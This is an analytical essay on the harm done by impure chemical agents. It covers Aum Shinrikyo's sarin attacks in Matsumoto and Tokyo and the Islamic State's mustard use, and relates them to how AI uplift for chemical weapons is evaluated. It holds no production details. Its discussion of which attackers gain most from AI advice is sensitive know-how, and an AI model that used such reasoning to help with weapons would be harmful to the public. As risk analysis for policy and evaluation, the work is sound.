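# How much harm degraded or impure chemical agents still cause

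## What makes a chemical weapon a technical failure

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used to kill or injure people. In the twentieth century, mostly states made such weapons in quantity. Two groups stand out as exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin in two Japanese cities in 1994 and 1995, and the Islamic State, a jihadist organisation, used sulfur mustard in Iraq and Syria from 2015. Both groups used chemicals that were poor by military standards and delivered them crudely.

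Specialists often call these attacks failures. A cataloguer at the US Justice Department, summarising Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), wrote of "the failure" of the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the gas did not cause the catastrophe the cult wanted, though the attack sent more than 5,000 people to hospital. But the same Justice Department catalogue, in its entry for Muir's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), calls the attack "well-timed and coordinated". These writers agree on the basic facts but apply different standards, and most of the confusion about what the two groups achieved comes from mixing those standards up.

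### What the agents do to people

Sarin is a nerve agent, a poison that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical messenger, acetylcholine, which an enzyme then clears away so that the muscle can relax. Nerve agents block this enzyme, as *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. It is published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban. Acetylcholine then builds up and keeps stimulating the muscles and glands. The victim's eyes water, their vision blurs, and they sweat, vomit and have trouble breathing. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014), a short medical review of the Tokyo case, reports that in severe cases the airways tighten and fill with secretions, the muscles twitch and then weaken, and the victim may have seizures, fall into a coma and lose the drive to breathe.

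Nerve agent injuries vary in severity. One person in a crowd may die while another, further away, goes home with a headache and dim vision. An attack can therefore injure a great many people while killing only a few.

Sulfur mustard is a blister agent that injures the skin, eyes and airways, often hours after exposure, so victims may not realize at first that they have been exposed. The blisters resemble severe burns, and the OPCW warns of blindness and permanent damage to the lungs and windpipe. It adds that blister agents cause many casualties, but only a small percentage of them are deaths. A low death toll after a mustard attack is therefore weak evidence that the mustard was of poor quality, because good mustard would be expected to produce roughly the same pattern.

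### Impure, degraded and below military quality

An impure agent contains a lot of material other than the intended toxic compound, while a degraded agent has lost some of that compound since it was made, and a batch can be both. These terms describe the agent's composition rather than the harm it can cause, because any toxic compound that remains acts on the body as it would in a purer sample.

Chemical weapons are usually judged against the agent that an army would accept. Zanders (1999) points out in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that armies never simply picked the most poisonous agent available. They balanced toxicity against practical needs, including the safety of their own troops, and were willing to give up some purity. Backers of one American nerve agent programme in the 1980s accepted a less pure product because they thought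 the gains in safety and convenience more than made up for it.

Military quality is therefore a standard for whether an agent is fit for military use, and a chemical that falls below it can still hurt people. Zanders expected that any agent terrorists made would be "well below" the quality of the military version. He also expected that an attack with it might kill relatively few people and leave most victims with short or low-level exposure, whose lasting effects doctors understood poorly. He wanted governments to fund research on those effects.

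The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, sets no minimum purity, strength or number of victims in its definition of them. Under Article II, a chemical is toxic if, by interfering with the workings of a living body, it can kill people or animals, temporarily disable them or permanently injure them, regardless of its origin or how it was made. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty allows, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

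Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention mentions deterioration only for weapons made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to be used as chemical weapons. According to the OPCW, states must still destroy these under the same conditions as other chemical weapons, though the deadlines and order of destruction may change. The convention entered into force in 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack, and it binds states, which must make its prohibitions part of their criminal law. Its definition of a chemical weapon still covers a bag of impure sarin intended for use against commuters, just as it covers a shell from an arsenal.

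### Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher, led Aum Shinrikyo and preached a coming Armageddon that only his followers would survive. Estimates of its worldwide membership in the mid-1990s ranged from 20,000 to 40,000, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. It recruited heavily in universities, and the five main perpetrators of the Tokyo attack were all science graduates of prestigious institutions, according to *A graphic warning from Japan* (Times Higher Education, 2005). Yet Aum used these resources badly. According to Zanders, it spread its money over rifles, a laser gun, an "earthquake machine" and a nuclear device as well as poisons, chose staff partly for their devotion, and suffered accidents and leaks. It carried out two large sarin attacks, the first in a residential district of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994 and the second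 on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995. Police raids and mass arrests followed. Successor groups still exist, and around 2020 Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counted more than 100 new recruits a year to the group now called Aleph.

The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, and declared a caliphate over territory in Iraq and Syria where millions of people lived. Governing this territory gave it much of what Aum had to buy, recruit or hide, including tax and oil revenue, a large university, industrial sites and trained engineers. Some of its members had relevant experience. In January 2015 the US military announced that an air strike near Mosul had killed Abu Malik, an engineer who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical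 weapons programme before he joined the jihadists. Reports of mustard attacks began in the summer of 2015, against Kurdish forces in northern Iraq and the Syrian town of Marea. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW later held the group responsible for mustard attacks in Syria on Marea in August 2015 and Um Hawsh in September 2016. When the group lost Mosul in July 2017, it lost much of the base that had made this work possible.

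By the standards of terrorist groups, both groups were rich, well staffed and, for some years, fairly safe from interruption. "Poor by military standards" means poor compared with the chemical corps of a large state.

### Three meanings of failure

A chemical attack may be called a failure because the product fell short of what an army would accept, because the attack did not get the attackers what they wanted, or because few people were harmed. Attacks often fail in one of these senses but not in another, and Aum's record alone includes most of the combinations.

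The Matsumoto attack failed as an assassination, but judging it only by that aim leaves out nearly everyone it hurt. The cult was targeting three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute, which it expected to lose. All three survived, with what Zanders calls relatively minor injuries, but the attack killed eight of their neighbours, by the official count, and injured many more people.

The Tokyo attack is harder to judge because people disagree about its aim. *Other Violent Incidents*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice of the crimes for which a court convicted Asahara, gives the purpose as killing an unspecified number of passengers. The attackers did that, with an official toll of 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Zanders gives the purpose as drawing the police away from imminent raids on the cult's buildings. By that measure the attack failed completely, since the police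 were inside those buildings within days. It also failed to achieve Aum's grandest ambition, to bring down the Japanese government and rule in its place, though almost any conceivable attack would have. The verdict depends on which purpose one picks, but the casualties are the same in each case.

An attack can also achieve its aim by killing only one person. In December 1994 Asahara decided that a company employee in Osaka was a spy, and his followers murdered the man with VX, another nerve agent.

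Some of Aum's efforts failed completely. In March 1994, its members tried to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement, but contaminated themselves. Aum's releases of what it hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no reported injuries. Most people picture failures like these when they hear that a terrorist weapon "didn't work", but the two big sarin attacks were very different.

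Military quality may not matter at all, as an American case that Zanders discusses alongside Aum's shows. In 1984 the Rajneesh sect in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning with salmonella, a common bacterium that no army would count as a warfare agent, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. Nobody died, and the sect dropped its plan to take over the county once it saw that the scheme would not change the result. Because the pathogen was biological, the case is not evidence about chemical weapons, but it does show that an attack can hurt many people even when the weapon lacks military quality and the plan fails.

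"Small harm" is also ambiguous. Casualties include both the dead and the injured, so an attack with 13 deaths and thousands of injuries is small if judged by deaths and large if judged by injuries. Writers who judge by deaths tend to find the Tokyo attack reassuring. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, for example, presents Aum as a historical lesson that might have made Bush administration officials more sceptical about al-Qaeda's chances of a large-scale attack with such weapons. That may well be right about attacks that kill thousands, but it leaves open how worried anyone should be about attacks that injure thousands.

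### Why the question reached AI policy

Developers of large AI models, and the governments that watch them, try to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. They use the term "uplift" for what a person can do with an AI model beyond what the same person could do with other available tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by Amazon staff, defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the marginal gain in a non-expert's ability that comes from the model and that public tools alone would not give. If a model repeats what any search engine would have turned up, the uplift is zero, however alarming the text looks.

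Gupta and colleagues also distinguish two forms of uplift. Generative uplift is help in producing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is help in improving an existing plan. A glossary entry in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) allows for both, since its test is whether the added capability creates or amplifies a risk.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, put the idea into a formula. Let H be how well people do on a task with ordinary tools, and HAI how well they do with the model as well. The uplift ratio is

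U = HAI / H

A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 3 means people did three times as well with it. If people could not do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call that case a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned an incapable person into a real threat, and want it scrutinized most closely.

The result of this formula depends a good deal on which meaning of failure the evaluator uses to define the task. Suppose an evaluator is scoring Aum in early 1995. If the task is "make an agent of military quality", Aum scores zero. It still scores zero if a model improves its work but leaves the product below the military line, so the evaluator records no uplift, whatever happens to the victims. If the task is "injure a large number of people", Aum already scores high without a model, so the evaluator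 flags nothing, and the whole question is how much worse the model would make things. The ratio does not help much with that question, since it is 2 both when the number of injured rises from 5 to 10 and when it rises from 5,000 to 10,000.

People find the rarity of chemical terrorism reassuring largely because they assume that making the weapons takes tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not convey. On this view, a chatbot's text can't replace years of laboratory experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They are writing about biology, where tacit knowledge may matter more or less than it does in chemistry. The record of chemical attacks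 raises a related worry that doesn't depend on what chatbots can teach. If attackers who never mastered the craft still filled hospitals, then the need for skill protects the public much less from bad weapons than from excellent ones.

There is a serious reply to this, based on points Zanders made long before anyone asked about AI. Aum had huge resources that few other terrorist groups could match, yet its results were rather poor. On this view, the barrier kept almost all groups from having any nerve agent, good or bad, and Aum got past it only at great expense. Even the poor work of Aum's scientists is far beyond what an ordinary person could do. The reply is compatible with the point it answers, but it applies to those who have nothing yet. It is little reassurance about a group that already has a bad weapon and wants a better one.

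Current assessments do not settle which of these deserves more concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed, but the studies it refers to concern biological weapons. *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), an expert survey by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, titles its chapter on chemical weapons "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution". How reassuring that is depends on a group's starting point. A group with no weapon may well still have none after an incremental gain, but Aum in 1995 already had a weapon that could injure thousands.

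## Three readings of the record

Analysts have drawn three lessons from the poor quality of Aum's sarin. Some say it shows that the need for skill protects the public. Others reply that even this poor sarin did too much harm for anyone to feel protected. A newer argument, with fewer declared supporters, is that the groups to fear are those that can already make a poor weapon, because they would gain the most from good advice.

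Few of these writers were arguing with each other. Zanders and his contemporaries wrote in the late 1990s, when they thought US officials were more worried about chemical terrorism than the facts justified. In 2011, people who had interviewed Aum's former leaders made the main case for taking crude weapons seriously. AI became part of the debate in the 2020s, mostly through discussions of biology.

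### Poor weapons as proof of a barrier

Zanders wanted to explain what happens between a group's decision to get a chemical weapon and its use of one. Many analysts of his time ignored this process and more or less assumed that any group that showed interest would eventually succeed. Zanders filled the gap with what he called the assimilation model, which came from the study of how states acquire such weapons.

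In the model, a group starts with an idea of the weapon it wants. It then has to cross a series of thresholds by securing money, trained people, equipment, secrecy and the continued backing of its own leaders. At each threshold it gives up something, such as time or a rival project, and sometimes it has to accept less than it wanted. The weapon it ends up with therefore differs from the one it imagined, and Zanders treats the difference as the sum of everything the group gave up. If the group has to give up too much, the programme fails outright, as Aum's anthrax and botulinum programmes did.

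In Zanders's account, a rich and determined group produces poor-quality sarin when the obstacles are high but not quite high enough to stop it.

The obstacles Zanders has in mind are largely organisational. A state can buy technology abroad and hire a specialist to solve one problem. A terrorist group has to work in secret, so it must recruit any specialist it needs and persuade him that its cause is just. Loose networks and small cells are good at hiding but bad at running a large technical project. Zanders thought that only a tightly organised group with a single ideology could run such a project without being discovered, and religious sects were his leading example. Even Aum, which fitted that description, left its installations to relatively unskilled believers. Its weapons developers also had to carry out the attacks, though they had little experience of planning an operation.

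Zanders argues that the ambition that led Aum to start a chemical programme also left the programme short of resources. A group that wants to bring down a state may well want a nerve agent, which a group trying to swing a local election doesn't need, but it will also want many other things, and Aum spread its people and money across all of them. Zanders concedes that Aum would probably have solved its technical problems if it had concentrated on chemical and biological weapons alone, but he thinks its goals ruled that out.

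Aum's priorities held it back at least as much as the chemistry did. That barrier is real but less dependable than it first looks, because a leader can change his priorities much faster than his followers can learn the chemistry.

Zanders also assumed that terrorists have no safe haven. The Islamic State later governed a large city for three years and didn't need to hide its engineers from the local police. If the need for secrecy had been the main obstacle, its mustard should have been good, but it was still poor by military standards. Coalition air strikes were another obstacle, so this isn't a clean test, but on balance the case supports Zanders's argument.

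In *Toxic Terror*, a book he edited on terrorist use of chemical and biological weapons, Tucker came to a similar view by considering public spending. After the Tokyo attack, the US Congress voted billions of dollars for counterterrorism, and much of the debate was about how vulnerable large cities were. Tucker objected that a modern city's vulnerability is potentially unlimited, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend and has to ask who is able to attack and who wants to.

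Tucker looked to the historical record for an answer. He cites Harvey McGeorge's 1994 survey, which counted more than 244 incidents of chemical or biological terrorism in 26 countries since the First World War, using a definition broad enough to include poisoned food and drugs. Only a quarter of the incidents had a political motive. In 1998 the FBI opened 146 investigations into threats or attempts involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, up from about a dozen a year before the late 1990s, but about 80 percent of alleged chemical and biological cases turned out to be hoaxes. Aum looked exceptional by comparison, and even with its own production plant it failed to devastate Tokyo. Tucker concluded that chemical terrorism is harder than some analysts claimed and that only a small subset of groups could do it effectively.

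He was not dismissive, though. He also wrote that the attack showed these weapons to be within the reach of sophisticated terrorist organisations.

Later sceptics put the point more sharply. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, contrasts Asahara's vision of a war between Japan and the United States with its result, "no more than the deaths of a dozen" people in the subway. This is a fair comment on Asahara's grandiosity, but a dozen is too low a measure of the harm, even if only deaths are counted, because it leaves out the people Aum's sarin killed in Matsumoto. Rosenau instead pointed to Aum's biological programme, which had money, dedication and motivation but produced no weapon capable of mass casualties. That complete failure is stronger evidence of a barrier, but to biological weapons rather than chemical ones.

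A similar argument has been made about AI, again concerning biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the language models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack over what the internet already offered. It also stressed that information is only one step, because someone still has to physically make and release something. Newer models may have made the first finding outdated, but the second point, which is essentially Zanders's, does not depend on how good the models are.

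### Would a bomb have killed more people?

Tucker's best-known claim about Tokyo is that the attack "probably inflicted fewer fatalities than a conventional bombing would have". Two attacks on commuter trains after his book was published provide a natural test. On 11 March 2004, ten bombs exploded on four trains in Madrid. On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked three London Underground trains and a bus. The table also includes two bombings of buildings in the United States that Zanders discusses, which were fresh in people's minds when he and Tucker wrote.

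| Attack | Deaths | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, sarin, 1995 | 13 | more than 5,800 |
| Madrid trains, bombs, 2004 | more than 190 | about 2,000 |
| London trains and bus, bombs, 2005 | 52 | more than 700 |
| World Trade Center, bomb, 1993 | 6 | about 1,000 |
| Oklahoma City, bomb, 1995 | 168 | about 500 |

The death tolls from both train bombings support Tucker. The Madrid bombs killed more than fourteen times as many people as the sarin in Tokyo did. In London, 39 of the 52 victims died on three trains, an average of 13 per train, compared with fewer than three per train on the five trains in Tokyo.

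But people remember the Madrid and London bombings because so many died, so a comparison with them is bound to make bombs look deadlier than they usually are. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed fewer people than the Tokyo attack. Tucker was about right to qualify his claim with "probably".

The order reverses for injuries. The official Tokyo figure is more than twice the Madrid and London figures combined. The injuries are not equally severe, since bombs maim people and many of the Tokyo victims had mild symptoms. Still, ranking the five attacks by total casualties gives a quite different list from ranking them by deaths.

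The comparison also shows that sarin, as Aum used it, was less deadly than some bombs, but not that Aum lacked the skill to produce it. It supports the argument that a group that only wants to kill commuters has little reason to choose nerve agents when explosives would serve it better. That is reassuring only about groups that think this way. Aum's leaders were attached to poisons well beyond their usefulness, and Zanders describes some of the sect's chemical assassinations as technological overkill, since it could have used more cost-effective means. Tucker thought that the invisible poison created pervasive fear and insecurity, which some groups may want.

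### Crude agents as danger enough

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study that did most to change how people saw Aum's chemical programme. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former members of the cult's leadership in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Wittes (2011) reprinted the report's summary observations in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. In the first observation, the most important here, Danzig and colleagues call the biological programme a failure, but the chemical programme "even more capable than would have been evident" from the release in Tokyo.

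If that is right, the subway attack is a poor measure of both what Aum could do and how high the skill barrier is. The study also concludes that chemical weapons are likely to be more accessible than biological ones to groups that want to kill substantial numbers of people.

CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports how Danzig explained the difference at the launch. Growing bacteria, he said, takes a hands-on feel that people acquire in a laboratory, whereas suitably trained chemists can get much further by following written procedures in a field they already know. Aum's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, was a virologist with little background in the bacteria he was trying to work with. Danzig's claim that tacit knowledge matters less in chemistry applies only to people who already have the training.

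Danzig and colleagues also interpret Aum's blunders in the opposite way from Zanders, who sees them as evidence of high obstacles. They describe a group that had accidents, misallocated its resources, believed bizarre things and kept going anyway. Significant failures came before its successes or alongside them. They argue that the authorities should treat such failures as a warning, because a group that persists may eventually succeed. Fox News' *Study* summarised the message as one about persistence and luck, in which even seemingly marginal groups can succeed if they have time for trial and error. The study uses the image of Russian roulette, where many chambers are harmless and some are loaded, and CNAS (2011) included it in its announcement.

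Danzig's team obtained material from interviews that nobody writing in 1999 had. But the people they interviewed were former leaders of a murderous cult, some of them under sentence of death, recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier. The team found that these leaders had exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, which is a reason for some caution about what they said later. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge this sort of problem and warn that even a retrospective assessment is full of gaps.

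Several findings by Danzig and colleagues also support a view quite close to Zanders's. Aum found it hard to deliver its agents effectively, and they expect other groups to have the same trouble. Keeping the work within the leadership protected the secret but cut the programme off from people with useful skills. The police were remarkably lax, yet even occasional or anticipated raids made the cult shelve its work several times. Danzig and colleagues don't find these obstacles reassuring, because Aum faced all of them and still injured thousands.

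Brent and McKelvey challenge the barrier more directly, arguing that tacit knowledge is less necessary than safety assessments of AI models suppose. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that language models can put those elements into words. They then questioned three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

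An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), states the objection more strongly, saying that assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge at all.

None of this is evidence about chemical weapons, because the virology is a different field and the Norwegian made an explosive. He is also a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up, blew themselves up or went to prison. Accurate text also doesn't guarantee a working result. The argument applies to nerve agents only if making them resembles making explosives in the respects that matter, which Brent and McKelvey don't claim to have shown.

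The Norwegian case is also hard to use against AI models because he succeeded years before anyone had a large language model to consult. If his success shows that the barrier was low, it was low without AI, and a model that repeats what he could already find adds little uplift. Brent and McKelvey can reply that most people are less patient than he was, and that a model might make up for this by gathering scattered advice, putting it in order and answering questions. That may be so, but they would then be claiming that models can supply some of what skilled people used to supply, rather than that tacit knowledge hardly matters. Whether models do this has to be measured.

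The case that crude weapons are bad enough has two parts, one about harm and one about access. The argument about harm rests on what happened to people in Matsumoto and Tokyo. Only the argument about access depends on a theory about skill. Danzig provides decent evidence for that theory as it applies to trained chemists, but there is little evidence for anyone else.

### Improvement as the real danger

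No single author in the chemical field argues that AI matters most to groups that can already make a poor-quality agent. Readers have to piece the argument together, and the closest published statement is about biology, though it concerns Aum.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that Endo, the biologist whose programme failed, might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant to give him tailored instructions and help with his problems. The paper then divides tacit knowledge into kinds to assess how much of the missing knowledge a model could provide. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, like the muscle memory for using a pipette, and an AI assistant may hardly affect it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could write down but usually don't. "Communal" knowledge is spread across several specialities, so no one person has all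 of it. A model trained on a wide range of texts might help with the weak and communal kinds.

This division gives the improvement argument its best support, though the paper doesn't draw that conclusion. If models can't provide hands-on skill, their advice is most useful to people who already have it. A chemist who has been stuck on a problem for a month may know at once how to apply a tip that a beginner might be unable to use.

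Zanders and Danzig weren't writing about AI, but their work strengthens the argument. Zanders writes that terrorists can't hire a consultant for a few weeks, because anyone who helps them has to join them. The terrorists Danzig describes could not bring in outside skills without risking the secret. A model that answered their questions would be something like that consultant, and it would be of much use only to a group with a project under way. If better advice reduced the number of trials a group needed, it would also reduce what Danzig and colleagues treat as a risk to the group and an opportunity for the police.

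Official assessments allow for this reading. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) reported growing evidence that general-purpose AI lowers some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts, but called the real-world effect unclear, partly because much of the key evidence is secret. The claim about experts is weak, but it does mean that beginners are not the only people who stand to gain.

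In chemistry, the nearest thing to support comes from a study by Gupta and colleagues, which measures improvement but doesn't argue that it is the greater danger. They found that help from scratch and improvement can diverge, and that in at least one field they moved in opposite directions, so measuring only help from scratch would be misleading. However, their participants all had limited training and were writing plans on paper, so their situation was very different from that of a group with a laboratory and a weapon.

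The argument has weaknesses. Endo is an awkward example because he had no working weapon to improve. A model that rescued his programme would have produced a first success, which is the case people already worry about. It is also unclear whether Aum would have listened to good advice. According to Danzig and colleagues, its hierarchy gave resources to people who were badly placed to judge the programmes, while Zanders blames its choice of priorities. A chatbot would fix neither problem. Aum's leader also funded an earthquake machine, so a lack of information may not have been his problem.

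*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* also raises the possibility of danger from people outside experienced groups. If AI assistants make laboratory work look easier, more people may try, which would increase the chance that one of them succeeds, even if the advice were mediocre.

### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether to count only the dead or everyone in hospital, which no further fact about sarin can settle. Tucker reports more than a thousand injured in Tokyo on the opening page of his book and, a few pages later, says that Aum did not succeed in inflicting mass casualties. He can say both only if "mass casualties" means something like mass deaths. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues write scenarios for chemical, biological and radiological attacks meant to cause 100 or more casualties, a number that Tokyo exceeded many times over.

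People also disagree about how far poor quality explains the low number of deaths. Those who trust the skill barrier and those who fear improvement both base their arguments on the idea that poor quality kept deaths down. If it did, the barrier saved lives in Tokyo, and a group that got past it would be much more dangerous. The two sides differ over whether groups will stay at the level Aum reached. If quality made little difference, both arguments are weaker, but the argument that crude agents already do enough harm is unaffected, because it rests on the casualties that occurred. Although Zanders emphasizes poor quality, he warns against assuming that a more toxic agent means more casualties. He calls the relationship far more complex and "not necessarily positive".

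The last difference is whose capability an assessment should measure. Gupta and colleagues tested only people with a little training. They reason that people with no training couldn't act on a model's guidance, while highly trained people already know enough to plan or execute an attack, so including them would mix their existing expertise with the model's help. They add that most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model *newly* enables someone who posed no credible threat before.

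The last of these reasons accurately describes the policies. The worry about mixing is weaker than it looks, because a control group deals with it. If experts do a task without the model and then with it, the difference is what the model added, however much they already knew. Gupta and colleagues make this comparison with their less skilled participants. The claim that skilled people already have the capability treats capability as all or nothing. Aum had the capability in that sense, but its leaders were plainly not satisfied with what they had.

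One can put the choice in a simple formula. Let N be the number of groups that might attack, p the chance that any one of them carries out an attack that hurts people, and h the number of casualties if it does. The expected harm is then

E = N × p × h

Help for beginners mainly raises p, and help for a group that already has a weapon mainly raises h. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 unskilled would-be attackers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that injures 100 people. The expected harm is 10 casualties, and a model that doubles their chances adds 10 more. Now suppose that one group has a crude weapon, has an even chance of using it, and would cause 1,000 casualties if it did. The expected harm is 500 casualties, and a model that makes the attack 10 percent worse adds 50. On these numbers, helping the experienced group adds more harm. But if there is only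 a 1 in 10 chance that such a group exists, the 50 falls to 5, and helping the beginners adds more.

Much therefore depends on how many groups have crude chemical weapons or soon will. Zanders expected very few, because he thought hardly anyone could match Aum's resources. Danzig and colleagues would add that outsiders are bad at counting such groups, since the Japanese police knew about Aum but did not grasp what it could do until it was too late.

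## Deaths, injuries and lasting illness after the Matsumoto and Tokyo sarin attacks

The official tolls are 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, and 8 dead and about 140 injured in Matsumoto. The death counts are close to certain, but the injury counts are much less certain because police, courts, doctors and benefit offices each counted different people. Published figures for the injured in Matsumoto range from about 140 to about 660.

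### Who counts as injured

The Tokyo figure of "more than 5,800" is the number of people who received a payment under a 2008 Japanese law to compensate victims of Aum's crimes, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency. It leaves out anyone who never applied. Ishimatsu (2020), the director of St. Luke's International Hospital in Tokyo, writes in a government-funded report on preserving the medical records that applications reportedly passed 6,000. He considers the number of applications the largest count of victims available.

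Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020), in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, cite another total from the Tokyo police, 6,226 injury reports. They then give the number of survivors as 6,213, which is 6,226 less the 13 dead, so the police total seems to include the people who died. Ishimatsu, however, says that the number of police reports is unknown. The disagreement hardly matters, since all these totals are within a few hundred of each other, but they include only people who came forward and so miss anyone who told nobody, such as a commuter whose sight went dim for a day.

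The reported death toll from the Tokyo attack has risen over the years. Rutting, Henmi and colleagues, a Swedish observer and Japanese doctors, counted ten dead in an early report, *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo*. Okumura, Takasu and colleagues, who treated victims at St. Luke's, soon reported 12, and Jiji Press gave 14 in *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (2025). Early counts inevitably miss people who die of their injuries later. One St. Luke's patient, whose heart doctors had restarted, died on the 23rd day after severe brain damage.

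Accounts of the Matsumoto attack from the 1990s give seven deaths rather than eight. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) reported seven deaths and about 600 poisoned residents and rescue staff. *Sarin experiences in Japan* (Yanagisawa, Morita and Nakajima, 2006) still gave 19 deaths for the two attacks together, which fits seven in Matsumoto and twelve in Tokyo. The eighth Matsumoto death was added to the count later.

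The official count of people injured in Matsumoto is about 140, while Sugiyama and colleagues put it at about 660. The gap is too wide to be explained by late additions to the count. The official figure comes from criminal trial records, and Japan's Ministry of Justice notes that the number of crimes prosecuted was limited to speed up Asahara's trial. The ministry doesn't say that prosecutors left out Matsumoto victims, but a court can convict without a full list of everyone who fell ill.

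For *Epidemiological Study of Sarin Poisoning in Matsumoto City, Japan* (1998), Nakajima, Ohta and colleagues sent questionnaires to all 2,052 people living or staying in the area around the release. They received 1,743 replies and identified 471 victims. If the people who didn't answer had fallen ill at the same rate, there would have been about 80 more victims, for a total of roughly 550 before adding any rescuers. That total is partly a guess, but it is close to the 600 that Morita and colleagues reported. On this evidence, 140 is far too low a count of the people the sarin made ill.

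### Deaths per hundred injured

A common way to express how lethal an attack was is to divide the deaths by the injured and multiply by 100. For Tokyo, using the official figures, this gives

13 / 5,800 × 100 ≈ 0.2

deaths per hundred injured. The table repeats the sum for the other counts, using the current official death toll for each attack.

| Attack and source of the injury count | Deaths | Injured | Deaths per 100 injured |
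|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, benefit payments | 13 | 5,800 | 0.2 |
| Tokyo, police reports | 13 | 6,213 | 0.2 |
| Matsumoto, Sugiyama and colleagues | 8 | 660 | 1.2 |
| Matsumoto, residents' survey | 8 | 471 | 1.7 |
| Matsumoto, trial records | 8 | 140 | 5.7 |

The Matsumoto attack appears either five or 25 times as lethal as the Tokyo attack, depending on how the victims are counted in each row. The Tokyo death rate also changes greatly under a stricter standard of injury. Vale (2005), in *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?*, classes 984 of the people who sought care in Tokyo as moderately poisoned. Dividing the 13 deaths by 984 gives 1.3%, slightly above the lower Matsumoto figure. This comparison is unfair because the 660 in Matsumoto include mild cases, but it is no more unfair than comparing 140 victims from a trial with 5,800 from a benefits office.

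Matsumoto probably had more deaths per injured person than Tokyo, since its ratio is several times higher even with the widest count for each attack. The counts don't support a more exact claim, or any inference from the ratio about the strength of the agent.

The ratio of deaths to injuries also falls when an attack injures more people without killing more. Suppose the Tokyo attack had mildly poisoned another 5,800 commuters and killed nobody else. Deaths per hundred injured would have halved, making the attack look less lethal even though it did more harm. A low ratio is therefore a poor reason to call an attack mild. A law that sets a minimum number of injuries would also need to specify whose count to use.

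### How badly people were hurt

The best evidence on severity in Tokyo comes from St. Luke's, which stands about 400 metres from Tsukiji Station, one of the stations affected. It received more patients than any other hospital in the city. Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, in *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, sorted the 641 people it saw that day:

| Condition at St. Luke's | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
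| Heart or breathing had stopped on arrival | 5 | 0.8% |
| Admitted with mild to moderate poisoning | 106 | 16.5% |
| Mild symptoms, sent home after six hours | 530 | 82.7% |

Two of the five critical patients died and the other three recovered completely. The 106 included four pregnant women. Okumura and colleagues report that 95 percent of the same patients had recovered and gone home within two to four days, and describe the agent as a "diluted form" of sarin.

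St. Luke's may not be typical of the city, since people who collapsed near Tsukiji would have gone there first. But it admitted 17 percent of its patients, which is fairly close to the citywide share of moderate cases. Vale's 984 moderate cases are a little under a fifth of the 5,000 or more people who sought care across Tokyo. Both are rough measures of the same thing, and they overlap because the city total includes the St. Luke's patients.

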